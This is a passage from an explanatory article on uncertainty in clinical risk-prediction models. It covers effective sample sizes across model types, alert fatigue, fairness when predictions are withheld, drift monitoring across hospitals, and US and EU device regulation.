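Patient A's five predictions ranged from 48% to 52%, which gives an effective sample size of 0.25/0.0002, or 1,250. Patient B's predictions ranged from 10% to 90%, which gives an effective sample size of 2.5. In a study of 1,214 heart-attack patients, only 28 had arrived in shock. A simple model based on age and shock gave those 28 patients effective sample sizes between 22 and 56, which are far more informative for them than the study's total of 1,214.

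Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues extended the method to machine learning in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (2025). They keep the training patients' features, draw new outcomes at random from the fitted model's risks, and retrain the model on the features and new outcomes. Doing this 200 times gives 200 models, and the variance of their predictions for a new patient goes into the formula. They trained five types of model on 23,034 heart-attack patients.

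| Model | Median effective sample size | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 to 63,125 |
| Elastic net (regression with a penalty on large weights) | 1,930 | 59 to 6,299 |
| XGBoost (decision trees added in sequence) | 353 | 3 to 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 to 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 to 1,643 |

The models' AUROCs on other patients were all between 0.82 and 0.83. An effective sample size therefore depends on both the patient and the model, so one hospital could tell a patient that there were 2,500 similar patients, and another could tell the same patient that there were four.

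The effective sample size is easier to explain than a variance, but it is no better at finding unfamiliar patients. By Toure and Stephens's approximation, mutual information is about 1/(2N), where N is the effective sample size, so the two scores rank patients in nearly the same order. The effective sample size also fails on extreme values. In the earlier example of a laboratory value typed as 10 instead of 1, it rises from about 58 to about 5 million because all the sampled risks are close to 100%. This effect, which the 2023 paper warns of, explains how one patient could have an effective sample size of 63,125 in a dataset of 23,034. A hospital that shows the effective sample size should first reject implausible input values and cap the result at the size of the training set.

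### Too many flags, and too much trust in their absence

Flags add to the alarms that hospital staff already have to deal with. Where unfamiliar patients are rare, nine in ten flags may be false, and staff will soon learn to dismiss them. Frequent predictions make this worse. A 20-bed intensive-care unit with hourly predictions produces 480 a day, so if a quarter were indeterminate, staff would receive 120 warnings a day.

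COMPOSER avoids this by sending no alerts for indeterminate records. It sent an average of 235 sepsis alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and after a nurse responded to one, it could not send another for that patient for 8 or 12 hours. Nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without responding. But an indeterminate record with no alert can look like a low-risk one, and Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how staff should treat the two differently. They suggest separating out indeterminate records with many missing values, for which the software could recommend more tests. A small marker beside the prediction would also show clinicians that a record is indeterminate, without interrupting them.

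The absence of a flag can also mislead. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer and compared their predictions for the same 100 patients. Larger training samples considerably reduced the uncertainty from limited data, but large differences remained between models that were built with different methods or trained on data from different populations or ways of measuring. The spread of a stochastic network trained on one hospital's data with one design would not include most of these differences, so its predictions could agree closely even when another equally reasonable model would disagree. The display should therefore never describe an unflagged prediction as "reliable" or "safe".

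### Fairness

Predictions tend to be more uncertain for patients from groups with few members in the training data, as Ruhe and colleagues found for an ethnic minority. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* also warns that uncertainty can differ greatly between ethnic groups, and that reducing it may require larger samples.

Suppose a hospital withholds predictions for 30% of patients in a minority group and 5% of everyone else. If the predictions help doctors treat patients earlier, the minority group loses this benefit six times as often. Showing all the predictions would remove that difference, but more of the group's patients would receive misleading ones. Setting a separate threshold for each group to withhold 5% in both has the same drawback, because another 25% of the minority patients would receive predictions based on the same inadequate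 data.

Neither choice is fair by itself. A better policy is to guarantee flagged patients a prompt assessment by a clinician and to check whether they wait longer or have more missed diagnoses than other patients. The hospital should report these results by group and collect more data where flags are common. If the clinician's assessment is as good as the prediction would have been, withholding the prediction does the patient little harm.

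An effective sample size can help reveal poor representation, but only for features that the model uses. Thomassen and colleagues imagine a patient who hears that a risk estimate is based on people of similar age and with similar illnesses, and asks whether any of them were women. If the model does not use sex as a feature, the effective sample size doesn't show whether any were.

Riley and colleagues report that patient groups generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. One member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant estimating a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable that estimate had been. The same person acknowledged that some patients would not want this information, so doctors should offer it rather than give it to everyone.

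### Monitoring several hospitals

When several hospitals use the same model, combining their data can hide a problem at one of them. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) compared one central monitor with a separate monitor for each site. The monitored model uses breast scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will remove all signs of the tumour. Each monitor applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the predicted probabilities, not to an uncertainty score.

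The researchers simulated drift at four sites by replacing some predictions with random values. They tried several kinds of reference data for the test.

| Monitor | Drifting batches detected | Unchanged batches without an alarm | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 55% | 93% | 0.67 |
| One per site, with the site's own reference data | 86% | 86% | 0.77 |
| One per site, with a reference that adapts over time | 82% | 79% | 0.74 |

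Separate monitors found much more of the drift but raised more false alarms. With four sites, the chance of at least one false alarm in any period is about 45%. The researchers also calculated the proportion of sites that had alarms at the same time. A high proportion points to a shared cause, such as a software update, while a single alarm suggests a local one, such as a new scanner.

The adaptive reference starts with data from all the sites and gradually gives more weight to the local hospital's predictions. It suits a new site without reference data of its own, but a slow drift that never triggers an alarm could become part of the reference. Keeping a fixed copy of the original reference for occasional comparison would guard against this.

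The evidence is preliminary. The drift was artificial, the test set had only 300 patients, and two sites had 11 and 14 reference patients. The F1 scores also varied widely between simulations, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

US regulations require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals also have reporting duties, and the FDA can order further monitoring of some devices. A 2022 law lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes, such as retraining under stated conditions. The San Diego team used this kind of plan for COMPOSER. These provisions cover harm and changes to the device, and none specifically requires an uncertainty flag.

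The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's safety and performance throughout its life. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a similar duty for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. It also requires automatic logs and human oversight, and the people responsible for oversight should know about the tendency to rely too much on AI. The European Commission proposed amendments to both laws in late 2025, so manufacturers need to check the current requirements and dates.

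The introductory recitals in the 2024 text of the AI Act, which explain the law but do not themselves impose duties, mention mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it encounters anomalies or operates outside set limits. A check that withholds predictions for unfamiliar patients would fit this description, but so would a simple rule that rejects impossible blood pressures. A manufacturer that chose an uncertainty flag would still have to show that it worked for the patients and purpose in question.
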